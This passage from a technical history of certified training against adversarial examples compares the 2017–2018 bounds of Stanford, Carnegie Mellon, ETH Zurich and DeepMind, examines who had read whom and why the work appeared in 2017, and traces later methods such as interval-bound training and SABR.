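Training also makes the verification problem easier. A verifier that has to work on every network faces the NP-completeness result from the Reluplex paper, but a trainer only needs to find one accurate network for which an easily computed bound is tight. Raghunathan and colleagues compared this to software. Rice's theorem, from 1953, implies that no procedure can decide most properties of arbitrary programs, yet programmers can write particular programs that a verifier can check. The comparison fits all four projects, although it came from the group that used semidefinite programs and not from ETH, whose method came from program analysis.

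The different starting points mattered for which networks each method could handle and how much computation it took.

| Group | Mathematical origin | Hidden layers | Activation functions | Computation for certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, first bound | semidefinite relaxation of MAXCUT | one | any with slopes between 0 and 1 | about 8 hours per network, then one run per image |
| Carnegie Mellon | linear programming duality | any number | ReLU | for each image, one pass per pixel and per undecided unit |
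| ETH Zurich | abstract interpretation | any number | any with a sound rule | about two runs per image with boxes, far more with zonotopes |
| DeepMind, first paper | Lagrangian duality | any number | any | repeated optimisation for each image and rival class |

Stanford's eight hours covered 10,000 test digits, which is only about three seconds per digit. The method also covers sigmoids, whose slope never exceeds a quarter, so the slope term shrinks to a quarter of its size. But it was built for the $\ell_\infty$ box, while Carnegie Mellon's method could use other ways of measuring a perturbation if one term in the formula was changed.

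The difference in depth was smaller in practice than in theory. In 2019, Mirman and colleagues wrote that the first attempts at certified training had worked on networks with at most two convolutional layers.

### The linear methods as one family

The example suggests that the linear methods are close relatives, and Salman and colleagues proved it. They wrote verification as a minimisation in which every activation must satisfy $a = \sigma(z)$ exactly, and then replaced each of these equations with a pair of inequalities:

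$$\underline\sigma(z) \;\le\; a \;\le\; \overline\sigma(z),$$

where the lower function is convex and the upper one concave. Intervals correspond to the constants 0 and $u$. DeepZ uses two parallel lines. Carnegie Mellon's backward pass uses the top edge of the triangle above and a line of slope $\alpha$ below. For a ReLU the tightest possible pair is the triangle itself, so no method in the family can give a better bound than the triangle does with the tightest ranges that the same relaxation can supply.

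Salman and colleagues proved in 2019 that this limit also applies to DeepMind's dual, even though the dual starts from the real ReLUs and not from a relaxation of them. Once the multipliers are fixed, the dual maximises a linear function of $z$ and $\sigma(z)$ along the activation's curve for each unit. A linear function has the same maximum over a curve as over the smallest convex set containing it, and for a ReLU that set is the triangle. DeepMind's own theorem had already covered ReLUs, and the 2019 proof extended the result to sigmoids, tanh, polynomials and max-pooling over windows that don't overlap.

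Carnegie Mellon and DeepMind had therefore found two ways to compute the same number. Dvijotham and colleagues pointed out that optimising Carnegie Mellon's $\alpha$ is a non-convex problem, whereas optimising DeepMind's multipliers is convex and therefore easier. Weng and colleagues also reached the relaxation. Their verifier Fast-Lin, published in 2018, does the same calculation as Carnegie Mellon's method with the fixed $\alpha$.

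Salman and colleagues called the shared limit a *convex relaxation barrier* and measured it by solving the linear programs exactly, including those that bound each hidden unit's values. The table gives some of their MNIST results. The true error lies within the range in the fourth column, which is sometimes wide because the exact solver was limited to an hour per problem.

| Training | Hidden layers | Radius | True error | Linear program, solved exactly | Carnegie Mellon's backward pass |
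|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 × 100 units | 0.03 | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| PGD | 1 × 500 units | 0.1 | 14.36–30.81% | 60.14% | 67.50% |
| PGD | 2 × 100 units | 0.1 | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Linear bound | 2 × 100 units | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Linear bound | 2 × 100 units | 0.3 | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

The network in the second row has the same design as the Stanford network. An exact solution to the linear program removes about 7 points from its gap of at least 37. The barrier hardly matters in the last two rows, because those networks were trained until the triangle fit them closely. Certified radii on ten MNIST images showed a similar pattern. For networks trained with the linear bound, the closest adversarial examples PGD found were less than 1.5 times as far away as the certified radius.

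Stanford's two bounds lie outside the family for different reasons. The first relaxes only the activations' slopes, not their values. The second relaxes all the ReLUs together in one matrix that also holds the products of different units, so it can use relationships within a layer that the triangle ignores. The barrier applies only to methods that treat each activation by itself, given its range. The tightest convex relaxation of an entire network would give the exact answer, but computing it is as hard as exact verification. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) got past the barrier with a tighter relaxation of single neurons.

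Salman and colleagues accepted that a loose bound could still be good for training, and cited DeepMind's interval results as an example, but they expected that "tighter estimates should lead to better results" in all cases. These interval results were already evidence against that, since the loosest bound in the family had trained the better networks on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255.

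## In what order did the papers appear, and who had read whom?

Raghunathan and colleagues at Stanford were first by a few days, submitting their paper anonymously to ICLR by the 27 October 2017 deadline. Wong and Kolter at Carnegie Mellon posted theirs under their own names on 2 November. Groups at ETH Zurich and DeepMind published in 2018, when both earlier papers were public.

| Date | Group | Event |
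|---|---|---|
| By 27 October 2017 | Stanford | submits its paper to ICLR anonymously (exact time unknown) |
| 1 November 2017 | Carnegie Mellon | creates a repository for its code |
| 2 November 2017 | Carnegie Mellon | posts the first version of its paper |
| 29 January 2018 | Stanford | posts its paper under the authors' names |
| 2 March 2018 | Carnegie Mellon | posts a second version |
| March 2018 | DeepMind | posts its paper on dual verification |
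| 30 April–3 May 2018 | Stanford | presents its paper at ICLR |
| May 2018 | ETH Zurich | presents AI2, its verifier (submission date unknown) |
| May 2018 | DeepMind | posts its paper on learned verifiers |
| May 2018 | Carnegie Mellon | posts its paper on larger networks |
| 8 June 2018 | Carnegie Mellon | posts a third version of its first paper |
| 10–15 July 2018 | ETH Zurich | presents DiffAI, its training system, at ICML (submission date unknown) |
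| 10–15 July 2018 | Carnegie Mellon | presents its first paper at ICML |
| August 2018 | DeepMind | presents its March paper at UAI |
| October 2018 | DeepMind | posts its paper on interval training |
| November 2018 | Stanford | posts its second semidefinite program |

The ETH dates are the least informative. Conferences choose their papers months in advance, so the work behind AI2 and DiffAI must be a good deal older than the table suggests. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates DiffAI's repository to 8 July 2018, two days before the conference opened, but the code in it could be much older.

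For the first two papers, the order depends on which event one counts. Stanford submitted first. Carnegie Mellon then had the first signed preprint, by 88 days, and Stanford had the first conference presentation, by about ten weeks. Citations tend to follow the preprints. Even the Stanford paper cites its rival as "Kolter & Wong (2017)", while other researchers cite Stanford's with the year 2018, so a reader who goes by the years will get the order wrong. (Kolter and Wong's 2017 paper is the same work as Wong and Kolter's 2018 paper. The names changed places between the early citations and the ICML version.)

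Raghunathan and colleagues posted the signed version on 29 January (still the evening of the 28th in California), about 20 hours before ICLR was due to announce its decisions. Unless the decisions came out early, they did not yet know whether the conference had accepted the paper.

### Were Stanford and Carnegie Mellon independent?

Wong and Kolter had seen the Stanford paper before they published. The first version of their paper cites it as an anonymous paper released "a few days prior", and a footnote explains that they could not consult its authors. The citation doesn't establish whether the Stanford paper influenced their work or was only added to their references.

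Wong and Kolter had very little time to draw more from the submission. Even if it became readable the moment the deadline passed and they opened it that afternoon, they would have had six days to prove that the dual of their linear program takes the form of a backward network, extend the calculation to the ranges of every hidden unit, write the code, run the experiments and write the paper. Training the MNIST network alone took ten hours. Ecosyste.ms dates their code repository to the early morning of 1 November, Pittsburgh time, a little over four days after the deadline. If the code was ready by then, they had even less time.

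A smaller influence is harder to rule out. Wong and Kolter could have had a verifier almost finished in October and taken only the idea of training on the bound from the Stanford work. The design of their method is some evidence against this, because it computes the bound in a single differentiable backward pass, which suits training well. But this isn't decisive, since Fast-Lin later used the same calculation for verification alone.

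The final version of the Stanford paper calls the Carnegie Mellon paper "parallel and independent work" and notes that it appeared shortly after an initial version of Stanford's own. Wong and Kolter likewise describe the Stanford paper as "concurrent", but Stanford's statement is better evidence of independence because the Stanford group had the earlier date and so had the most to gain from suggesting that somebody had borrowed its idea.

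The methods also draw on different earlier work. Wong and Kolter, at Carnegie Mellon, use the ReLU relaxation from Ehlers's exact verifier and credit him. The Stanford paper, by Raghunathan and colleagues, does not cite Ehlers, and its relaxation goes back to Goemans and Williamson's work on MAXCUT. Wong and Kolter present their method as the next step in applying *robust optimisation* to adversarial examples. This older field studies how to optimise when some of the data can vary within a known set. Raghunathan and colleagues mention the field only to explain that applying it directly would leave them with the same intractable worst-case problem they started with.

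Jacob Steinhardt of the Stanford group had also published related work with other colleagues in 2017, on certified defenses against attackers who tamper with a system's training data. The Stanford paper cites that work in its survey of other certificates.

The two groups had read much of the same work. Both cite Reluplex, the exact measurements by Carlini and colleagues, Mądry and colleagues on adversarial training, and Hein and Andriushchenko's guarantee from May 2017. Both also saw gaps in that guarantee. Wong and Kolter point out that Hein and Andriushchenko trained on a surrogate for their bound, and Raghunathan and colleagues point out that they had shown how to compute it efficiently only for the Euclidean norm. Because both groups started from the same unfinished work, it is less of a coincidence that they produced similar plans within the same week.

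The papers and their timestamps cannot rule out a conversation between the two groups at a conference in the summer of 2017. A set of Carnegie Mellon lecture slides, *15 780 graduate artificial intelligence adversarial*, presents convex relaxation as "our work" and lists the Stanford paper with four others as "also related", without ranking them or explaining the timing. Still, the short gap, the different mathematics and Stanford's statement all suggest that the groups worked independently, and a shared reading list would be far from enough to cast doubt on that.

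### Contact after November

The two groups were soon in contact. Wong and Kolter supplied the network that the Stanford group's final version uses to compare the two bounds. That version also gives 5.7% as the certified error of Carnegie Mellon's convolutional network. Wong and Kolter's first version reported 8.4% and their ICML version 5.8%, so the Stanford group probably got its figure from an intermediate draft or from Wong and Kolter directly.

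The Stanford group also obtained figures from Carlini's team, which reported that its network of 72 hidden units misclassified six of ten test images at radius 0.05. The network had misclassified four of those six even without alteration.

Carnegie Mellon's linear program probably influenced Stanford's second semidefinite program. A NIPS reviewer of the November 2018 paper by Raghunathan and colleagues wrote that it "builds on the linear programming approach of Kolter and Wong". Unlike Stanford's first method, the second constrains the input and output of every ReLU for one image at a time, as Carnegie Mellon's does. The semidefinite relaxation of those constraints was Stanford's own, and Ehlers's work could equally have suggested the set-up, but by then the Stanford group knew Carnegie Mellon's method well enough to have tested it on its own network.

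### What ETH Zurich knew

Mirman and colleagues credited Carnegie Mellon with the first defense of this kind, so they had read at least the preprint by the time they finished DiffAI. Even if they had the idea on their own, they therefore cannot count as independent discoverers of certified training as the first two groups can.

The Zurich group may well have had the idea on its own, since its experiments with AI2 pointed towards it, but the published texts don't establish whether anyone there thought of it before reading Wong and Kolter's paper from Carnegie Mellon. The group's technique, however, came from program analysis by way of AI2, and nothing in Wong and Kolter's paper resembles it.

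There is no sign of influence in the other direction at this stage. Wong and Kolter's ICML version covers exact solvers, Lipschitz bounds and several other guarantees, but its related work section does not mention AI2.

If Mirman and colleagues meant to credit Carnegie Mellon with the first certified training of any kind, they were wrong, because Stanford's first method appeared a few days earlier. But that method could not handle networks with more than one hidden layer, and for those Carnegie Mellon was first. The mistake, if it was one, is understandable, because an anonymous conference submission like Stanford's is easier to overlook than a signed preprint.

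### What DeepMind knew

DeepMind's knowledge of earlier work is the easiest to document. In the August 2018 version of their first paper, Dvijotham and colleagues say that groups at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford had already used the same general strategy. They call their own work "complementary" because it extends verification to more kinds of network, while the earlier groups changed how networks are trained. They also say that Stanford's method and Hein and Andriushchenko's both start from the exact formula for a linear classifier.

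The August text only shows what the DeepMind team had read by August. The first version came out in March, when Stanford's signed preprint had been public for at least a month and Carnegie Mellon's for about four, so the team had probably already read both. Its technique was still different. When fully optimized, the two duals give the same bound for ReLUs, but this follows from a theorem and is not evidence of copying.

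When DeepMind moved to training in May 2018, it was plainly responding to Carnegie Mellon's work, since it compared its certified errors with Carnegie Mellon's published ones and explained why it preferred its own dual. In the same month, Carnegie Mellon, in its paper on larger networks, aimed to beat DeepMind's 80% certified error on CIFAR-10. The groups were openly competing within about seven months of the first preprint.

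ETH and DeepMind seem to have worked separately for longer. Neither the introduction nor the related-work section of DeepMind's August text mentions AI2 or DiffAI. By October, Gowal and colleagues had checked with ETH what its radius on CIFAR-10 meant.

It is hard to say whether DeepMind or ETH used interval training first. DeepMind's May paper included it as a baseline, about six weeks before ETH presented DiffAI's box domain. But ETH must have submitted DiffAI some time before the July conference, so it probably had the method first. ETH also proposed intervals as a training method in their own right, whereas DeepMind did so only in October. DeepMind developed the recipe that made intervals work at large radii, and Gowal and colleagues later published it in peer-reviewed form.

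### Competing claims to be first

The Stanford group was the first to train a network to minimise a proven bound on the damage from any perturbation in a box around each image. Others had already computed certificates. Osbert Bastani and colleagues published a fast method in 2016, but it works only if the box is so small that no ReLU switches on or off inside it. The Stanford group found that this condition failed for its own networks at the radii it cared about. Hein and Andriushchenko's 2017 guarantee had no such restriction, but they did not train on it.

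Wong and Kolter claimed that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs were "by far the largest verified networks to date". That may have been true in November 2017. By the time they repeated it at ICML in July 2018, ETH had published AI2's proofs for a network with about 53,000 neurons, roughly ten times the size of Wong and Kolter's MNIST network. The claim holds only if one excludes AI2's proofs because they covered brightening and not the full box. At the same conference, ETH presented DiffAI's full-box certificates for even larger networks.

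Another paper from the same ICLR round arguably belongs beside Stanford's. Aman Sinha and colleagues, also at Stanford, proposed a certified defense against an attacker who shifts the whole distribution of the data. The attacker's limit is a *Wasserstein distance*, the average distance one has to move probability to turn one distribution into another. Such an attacker can change a few images a great deal and leave the rest alone, as long as the average change stays within the limit. The guarantee bounds the average loss over the shifted data, and under suitable assumptions it extends to data the network has not seen. Wong and Kolter acknowledged that their own method did not offer that extension, but they saw no clear way to translate the guarantee into one for a box around a particular image.

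## Did broken defenses, conference deadlines or something else set the timing?

Conference deadlines largely explain why the first two papers came out in the same week, but not why they came out in 2017. The most likely explanation for the year is a few papers from that spring and summer, which gave both groups a precise problem and partial solutions. Broken defenses gave researchers a reason to want proofs, but they had already had that reason for more than a year.

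### The arms race as a motive

Both of the first papers open with the failure of earlier defenses. Raghunathan and colleagues at Stanford ask in their abstract, "Can we somehow end this arms race?" They name two defenses that stronger attacks had beaten, defensive distillation and adversarial training against a single-step attack. Wong and Kolter at Carnegie Mellon also begin with distillation, and in the ICML version of their paper they call the situation "untenable". Another of their examples dates from July 2017, when Jiajun Lu and colleagues argued that adversarial examples were no threat to object detection in self-driving cars, because changes in distance and angle disrupted them. By the end of that month, Anish Athalye and Ilya Sutskever had made some that survived rotation and scaling.

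Introductions are weak evidence of what started a project, since researchers write them to persuade reviewers and often write them last. The Stanford method is better evidence because it limits the steepest slope anywhere in the box, whereas several broken defenses had flattened the loss only at the training images. That known failure probably shaped the mathematics as well as the introduction.

The dates fit this explanation less well. Carlini and Wagner had broken distillation by August 2016, fourteen months before the Stanford group submitted its paper. Their large study with Athalye came out three months after the first two papers, and Wong and Kolter could mention it only in a later version. The study may have made readers and reviewers more receptive to certificates, and it came early enough to influence later projects.

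DeepMind's first paper is the most likely case of such influence. In the August 2018 version, Dvijotham and colleagues cite the Athalye study and a paper by Jonathan Uesato and colleagues as proof that a weak attack can make a fragile network look robust. Uesato's paper also came from DeepMind, in February 2018, and Pushmeet Kohli worked on both that paper and the verifier. So at least one member of the team had been studying misleading evaluations a month before the verifier appeared, although the team could have added the citations at any time up to August.

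Gehr and colleagues at ETH Zurich built AI2 because existing verifiers could not handle large networks. They calculate that brightening a single picture of an 8 can produce more than $10^{1154}$ altered versions. That is too many to test individually, and the solvers that could reason about all of them together were too slow. Their case for building a verifier hardly mentions failed defenses, and they treat defenses mainly as something the verifier can be used to compare.

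Broken defenses alone also can't explain why a few researchers turned to certificates, because everyone in the field knew that defenses were being broken. Most researchers who set out to replace a broken defense built another one that they could test only with attacks, like the nine in the Athalye study.

### What the deadlines explain

The 2018 call for papers for ICLR's Conference Track set the deadline at 5 p.m. Eastern time on 27 October 2017. As in the previous year, ICLR put submissions on OpenReview, a website where anyone could read the papers and anyone with an account could comment. For 2018, it began hiding authors' names during review. The site supplied a reference with each submission's title, year and web address but no names, so that other researchers could still cite it. Wong and Kolter could therefore read a rival paper within days and cite it without knowing whose it was.

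Most conferences keep submissions confidential. Had the Stanford group chosen one of those, the first public trace of its work might have been the signed preprint of 29 January 2018, and Carnegie Mellon would appear to have been first by three months. (ICLR allowed authors to post signed copies elsewhere at any time, so the group could have put its name to the work in October.)

The conference calendar also made October a natural month for this work to appear. Of the three largest machine-learning conferences, NIPS had closed its 2017 submissions in May, and ICML's deadline was 9 February 2018. ICLR, with its October deadline, was the first open to a project that built on papers from May and June 2017.

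That leaves Carnegie Mellon's preprint, which appeared six days after the ICLR deadline and three months before ICML's. Suppose that each group, left to itself, was equally likely to finish on any day of a given year. The chance that the two would finish within six days of each other is then

$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{6}{365}\Big)^2 \approx 3\% .$$

This calculation is crude, and coincidences easily look impressive in hindsight, but 3% is low enough to suggest that the two dates were connected. Wong and Kolter may also have been aiming for the ICLR deadline and finished a few days late. Or they may have had a result nearly ready, seen the Stanford submission, and posted what they had so that nobody would mistake their work for a follow-up.

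The November version has far fewer experiments than the ICML one, which makes a hurried posting plausible but doesn't establish it. Many first preprints are similarly limited, and authors who had just missed a deadline would also have had an unpolished draft.

The later dates also follow the conference calendar closely. Carnegie Mellon's paper and ETH's DiffAI both appeared at ICML, so both groups had submitted by 9 February. Mirman and colleagues therefore had a version of DiffAI ready within about 14 weeks of Carnegie Mellon's preprint. UAI's deadline fell in early March, and DeepMind posted its verifier that month. NIPS submissions closed on 18 May, and the second papers from DeepMind and Carnegie Mellon both came out before the end of May. Deadlines can bunch together projects that began months apart, but only if each group has a method ready to submit.

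### How old were the ingredients?

Little of the mathematics was new in 2017.

| Ingredient | Available from | Group that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract interpretation | 1977 | ETH Zurich |
| Semidefinite relaxation of MAXCUT | 1995 | Stanford |
| SeDuMi, a solver for semidefinite programs | 1999 | Stanford |
| Zonotopes in program analysis | 2009 | ETH Zurich |
| Robust optimisation of linear classifiers | 2009 | Carnegie Mellon |
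| TensorFlow, software for training networks | November 2015 | Stanford |
| Ehlers's triangles around the ReLU | May 2017 | Carnegie Mellon |
| The min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues | June 2017 | Carnegie Mellon |

Researchers discovered adversarial examples in neural networks in late 2013. From then on, anybody who knew the MAXCUT relaxation could in principle have derived Stanford's bound. Stanford's network had only 500 hidden units, so computing power was not an obstacle. Program analysts had tried their methods on neural networks even before that discovery. Gehr and colleagues mention a 2010 attempt by Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella that succeeded on a network of six neurons.

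The recent entries in the table matter more for the timing. Robust optimisation had long dealt with linear classifiers, and Ian Goodfellow and colleagues connected it to adversarial examples in 2014, but Mądry and colleagues made the min-max problem the standard way to describe a defense for deep networks. Once a researcher has written the task as a minimisation with an intractable maximum inside it, replacing the maximum with an upper bound is a fairly obvious next step, at least for someone trained in convex optimisation.

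Both groups cite exact verifiers but reject them as too slow for training. By September 2017 the field had methods for proving that a network was robust and methods for training networks to be more robust, but none that did both. Carlini and his colleagues had just found that training could make a network much easier to verify.

A machine-learning project ordinarily takes four to six months, so work that started from the papers of May and June would be finished in about October or November. This explanation is simple and probably right, but the dates would partly fit anyway, because nearly every machine-learning paper cites work from the previous six months, whatever prompted it. Ehlers's triangle is better evidence than an ordinary citation because Carnegie Mellon's method uses it directly. Even so, two specialists in optimisation could have found the triangle without him.

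*Automatic differentiation*, software that computes gradients from a calculation's code, helped both groups. But researchers had had such toolkits for years, and the Stanford group still had to add its own largest-eigenvalue calculation to TensorFlow, using a routine from the scientific library SciPy. The software sped up the experiments but does little to explain why they happened in 2017.

### More researchers and new money

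Submissions to ICLR roughly doubled between 2017 and 2018. Paper Copilot, a website that collects conference statistics, lists 490 for 2017 and 1,013 for 2018. The 2018 figure includes 60 withdrawn papers, while the site lists no withdrawals for 2017, so submissions may not have quite doubled.

Growth of this kind raises the odds of a coincidence faster than it raises the number of papers. Among 490 papers there are about 120,000 possible pairs, and among 1,013 about 513,000. If the chance that any two papers share an idea stays the same, a conference that doubles in size should see about four times as many near-duplicates. That makes it less surprising that some idea had two discoverers in October 2017. It doesn't explain why that idea was certified defenses, because it would apply equally to a new way of translating text or generating images.

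Some grants were more closely related to the topic. Wong and Kolter credit a Young Faculty Award from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, and its grant number dates it to the 2017 fiscal year. In May 2017, Open Philanthropy awarded $1,337,600 for AI safety research by Percy Liang and about three graduate students at Stanford, according to its *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* (2017). The four-year grant began in July, less than four months before the ICLR deadline. Robustness against adversarial attacks was one of four topics that Liang planned to choose from, so the grant probably paid for some of the work on the semidefinite bound.

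According to the grant record, Liang was already considering adversarial robustness by May 2017, a month before Mądry and colleagues published their min-max paper. In June, Steinhardt and Liang released their work with Pang Wei Koh on tampered training data. The Stanford group was therefore already interested in adversarial robustness and computing upper bounds on an attacker's damage before the min-max paper could have prompted either.

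Neither grant was specifically for certified training. Open Philanthropy deliberately left Liang's agenda open, and its staff disagreed with him about which problems were most promising. DeepMind, a company laboratory, needed no outside grant to start a project. Funding let people pursue an interest they already had, and two funders with very different purposes backed researchers who then converged on the same problem.

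### Three contemporaries

If the causes were general, other groups should have been looking for guarantees at about the same time, and several were. The clearest case is Aman Sinha, Hongseok Namkoong and John Duchi, whose defense against shifted data was in the same ICLR round as the paper by Raghunathan and colleagues. For each training image, their method looks for the altered image that maximises

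$$L(\theta, x', y) - \gamma\, \|x' - x\|_2^2 ,$$

where $\gamma$ is a price on the distance moved. If the loss is smooth and the price is high enough, this expression has a single peak, so simple gradient steps find the true maximum. The high price also limits the guarantee to fairly small shifts. Sinha and his colleagues could not have taken the idea from Carnegie Mellon's preprint, which did not yet exist. They were at Stanford, however, so they are weaker evidence of independent interest than a group elsewhere would be.

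In February 2018, Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues at Columbia University released PixelDP, which adds random noise inside the network and averages the predictions over many runs. A theorem from *differential privacy*, a theory developed to hide any one person's record in a database, then limits how far a small change to the image can move the average. The certificate holds with a chosen high probability, because PixelDP estimates the average from a finite number of runs.

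Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues followed with Fast-Lin in April. It bounds every hidden unit above and below by linear functions of the pixels, using two parallel lines for each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative. They presented it at ICML, so they too had submitted it by 9 February.

PixelDP and Fast-Lin came after the first two certified-training papers and could have been responses to them, but Weng's group was already trying to measure the worst case around an image before either of those papers was public. In the October 2017 ICLR round, it submitted CLEVER, which samples slopes around an image and uses the statistics of extreme values to estimate the steepest one. Hein and Andriushchenko had bounded the same quantity in their May 2017 guarantee, but CLEVER only estimates it and so provides no guarantee.

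The defenses used semidefinite programs, linear programs, transport distances and differential privacy, which have no recent breakthrough in common. This counts against explaining the timing by a new technique. The researchers shared a problem that was stated precisely enough for specialists from several fields to see how they could use tools they already had.

### Multiple discovery

The sociologist Robert K. Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that several people usually make the same scientific discovery independently. In his view, once the necessary knowledge exists and enough researchers are paying attention to a problem, the result no longer depends on any one of them. He thought that many discoveries only appeared solitary because other researchers dropped the same work when they learned that somebody had beaten them to it. He also took scientists'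 rush to publish as a sign that they expected rivals.

The events of 2017 fit this account well. The mathematics had been available for years, attention to the problem had grown quickly, and without Raghunathan and colleagues' paper, the field would still have had certified training a week later. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon may even have rushed to publish.

However, almost no history could contradict Merton's theory if a solitary discovery counts as an interrupted multiple. The Stanford and Carnegie Mellon papers are more informative than most cases because both groups finished their work, and the second had too little time to build its method from the first group's.

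A different objection is that "multiples" are often different discoveries that later writers put under one name. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, made this point in 1959 about energy conservation. He found that the dozen people historians credited with discovering it had said quite different things, which looked like one discovery only after physicists had the finished theory.

The same objection applies to certified training. Two groups discovered it independently within a week if it is defined broadly as training a network to minimise a proven bound on its worst-case loss. But their theorems have little in common, and each group's earlier work helps to explain what it found. The Stanford group had already developed certificates against data tampering. Kolter, of the Carnegie Mellon group, had published OptNet with Brandon Amos in March 2017, a method for placing an optimisation problem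 inside a network and differentiating through it. The closest mathematical match among all these papers is between Carnegie Mellon's backward pass and Fast-Lin, but this may not be a case of independent discovery, because Weng and colleagues had three months to read the Carnegie Mellon preprint before they submitted their own paper.

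## Which of the ideas lasted?

Interval bounds, the loosest of the 2018 methods, became the basis of certified training. The linear bounds from Carnegie Mellon and DeepMind are now used mainly inside verifiers, and Stanford's semidefinite programs are still too slow for large networks. The groups all trained against a proven upper bound, but since about 2023 the best certified ReLU networks have been trained with losses that are not proven upper bounds, and their robustness is proved separately after training.

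The first important successor was CROWN-IBP, presented at ICLR in 2020 by Huan Zhang and colleagues, including Gowal and Stanforth of DeepMind. Carnegie Mellon's method used most of its computation to find the range of every hidden unit. CROWN-IBP computes those ranges with interval bounds and runs a linear backward pass only for the final margins. As the training radius grows, the loss shifts from the linear bound to the plain interval bound.

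In 2021 Zhouxing Shi and colleagues made interval training faster and more stable. They chose starting weights that stop the intervals from exploding with depth and put batch normalisation before every ReLU. Batch normalisation helps interval training, although it had loosened Carnegie Mellon's bound. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark of certified training, reports that every later interval-based method has adopted these changes.

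### Why tighter bounds often train worse

DeepMind's experiments did not explain why a loose bound should produce better networks than a tight one. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same small convolutional network on MNIST with five relaxations. They certified each network at radius 0.3 using the relaxation it was trained with. The tightness score measures how much each relaxation can certify on an ordinary network, over a range of radii.

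| Relaxation | Tightness score | Certified error after training |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 13.2% |
| Hybrid zonotope | 1.76 | 16.3% |
| CROWN-IBP without the shift to intervals | 2.15 | 24.6% |
| DeepZ, or Carnegie Mellon's backward pass | 3.00 | 30.2% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 29.8% |

On any given network, the hybrid zonotope certifies every image that intervals certify, so the best network for the zonotope certifies at least as many images as the best one for intervals. The tighter bound's worse results must therefore come from gradient descent finding worse weights. Jovanović and colleagues propose two reasons for this.

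The first is that some of the losses jump, as the loss from ETH's zSwitch rule can. Suppose that an input $x$ lies between $-1$ and 1, that a network computes $\max(0, x + w) + 1$, and that training can change only $w$. For every $w$ up to 1, the true minimum of the output is 1. CROWN, a successor to Fast-Lin, bounds an undecided ReLU from below with a flat line if the unit's range extends at least as far below zero as above it, and with a line of slope 1 otherwise. As $w$ rises past 0, CROWN switches from the flat line to the sloped one, and its lower bound on the output drops from 1 to $w$, which is almost 0. The gradient on one side of the jump gives no information about the other side, so gradient descent can cross the jump into a region it never leaves.

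Carnegie Mellon's backward pass has no such jumps, yet it gave the highest certified error of the five. The proposed reason is the bound's *sensitivity* to changes in the weights. Each undecided ReLU multiplies a weight by $u/(u-l)$, and both $u$ and $l$ depend on the weights of earlier layers. These fractions combine from layer to layer. When the first-layer weights move along a line, the bound therefore changes as a ratio of two polynomials, whereas interval bounds stay piecewise linear at any depth. With three linear layers of 100 units each, the degree of that ratio is at most 60,000. Functions of this kind can have a great many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

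This explanation fits the table, but the five relaxations differ in several ways at once, so comparing them cannot establish a cause. Jovanović and colleagues also tried to repair the tighter relaxations by removing the jumps. This usually made a bound looser or introduced jumps elsewhere, and none of the repaired versions beat intervals.

A later experiment is more convincing because it changed the loss surface without changing the relaxations. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) averaged the loss over small random changes to the weights, which turns jumps into slopes and flattens shallow local optima. With ordinary gradients, the certified errors in one comparison were 8.77% for intervals and 9.96% for DeepPoly, a relaxation from ETH Zurich that is mathematically identical to CROWN. With smoothing,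 they were 9.54% for intervals and 8.12% for DeepPoly, so the tighter bound now produced the better network, as one would expect if the rough loss surface had been the problem. The improvement over ordinary interval training was only 0.65 percentage points, though, and the amount of smoothing has to be chosen carefully. In one test, random changes with a standard deviation of 0.00005 removed a bad local optimum, while changes ten times as large flattened the loss almost completely.

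### Training without an upper bound

Most researchers kept using intervals and tried to reduce the resulting loss of ordinary accuracy. Interval training pushes the weights to keep every range narrow across the box, which leaves the network less free to fit the images.

SABR, which Mark Müller and colleagues at ETH Zurich published in 2023, applies intervals to only a small part of the box. For each training image it works as follows:

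1. PGD searches the full box of radius $\epsilon$ for a bad point.
2. The program places a smaller box, of radius $\lambda\epsilon$, around that point, and shifts it if necessary so that it lies entirely inside the full box.
3. Interval propagation bounds the margins over the small box, and the training loss uses those bounds.

With $\lambda = 1$ this is interval training, and with $\lambda = 0$ it is adversarial training. The network that served to compare the four groups' bounds shows the effect. It has two inputs between $-1$ and 1 and the margin

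$$m = 2.5 - \max(0, x_1 + x_2) - \max(0, x_1 - x_2),$$

which never falls below 0.5. Intervals over the full box give a bound of $-1.5$. Suppose PGD finds the point $(1, 0)$, where the margin is 0.5, and let $\lambda$ be 0.2. The small box then has its centre at $(0.8, 0)$, both hidden units have the range $[0.4, 1.2]$, and the interval bound is $2.5 - 2.4 = 0.1$. That is far closer to the truth, but it proves nothing about the rest of the full box. A sound verifier has to check the finished network afterwards.

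Other methods mix attacks and intervals differently. TAPS uses intervals for the first part of the network and PGD for the rest, so that the overestimate from one partly cancels the underestimate from the other. MTL-IBP simply adds the two losses. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), whose contributors include Dvijotham and Stanforth, defines it as

$$(1-\alpha)\, L(f(x_{\text{adv}}), y) + \alpha\, L_{\text{ver}}(f(x), y),$$

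where $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the image that the attack found and $L_{\text{ver}}$ is the interval loss.

The interval term often needs very little weight. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) varied its weight, $\alpha$, between 0.0005 and 0.05 on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. As $\alpha$ fell, accuracy on unaltered and attacked images rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

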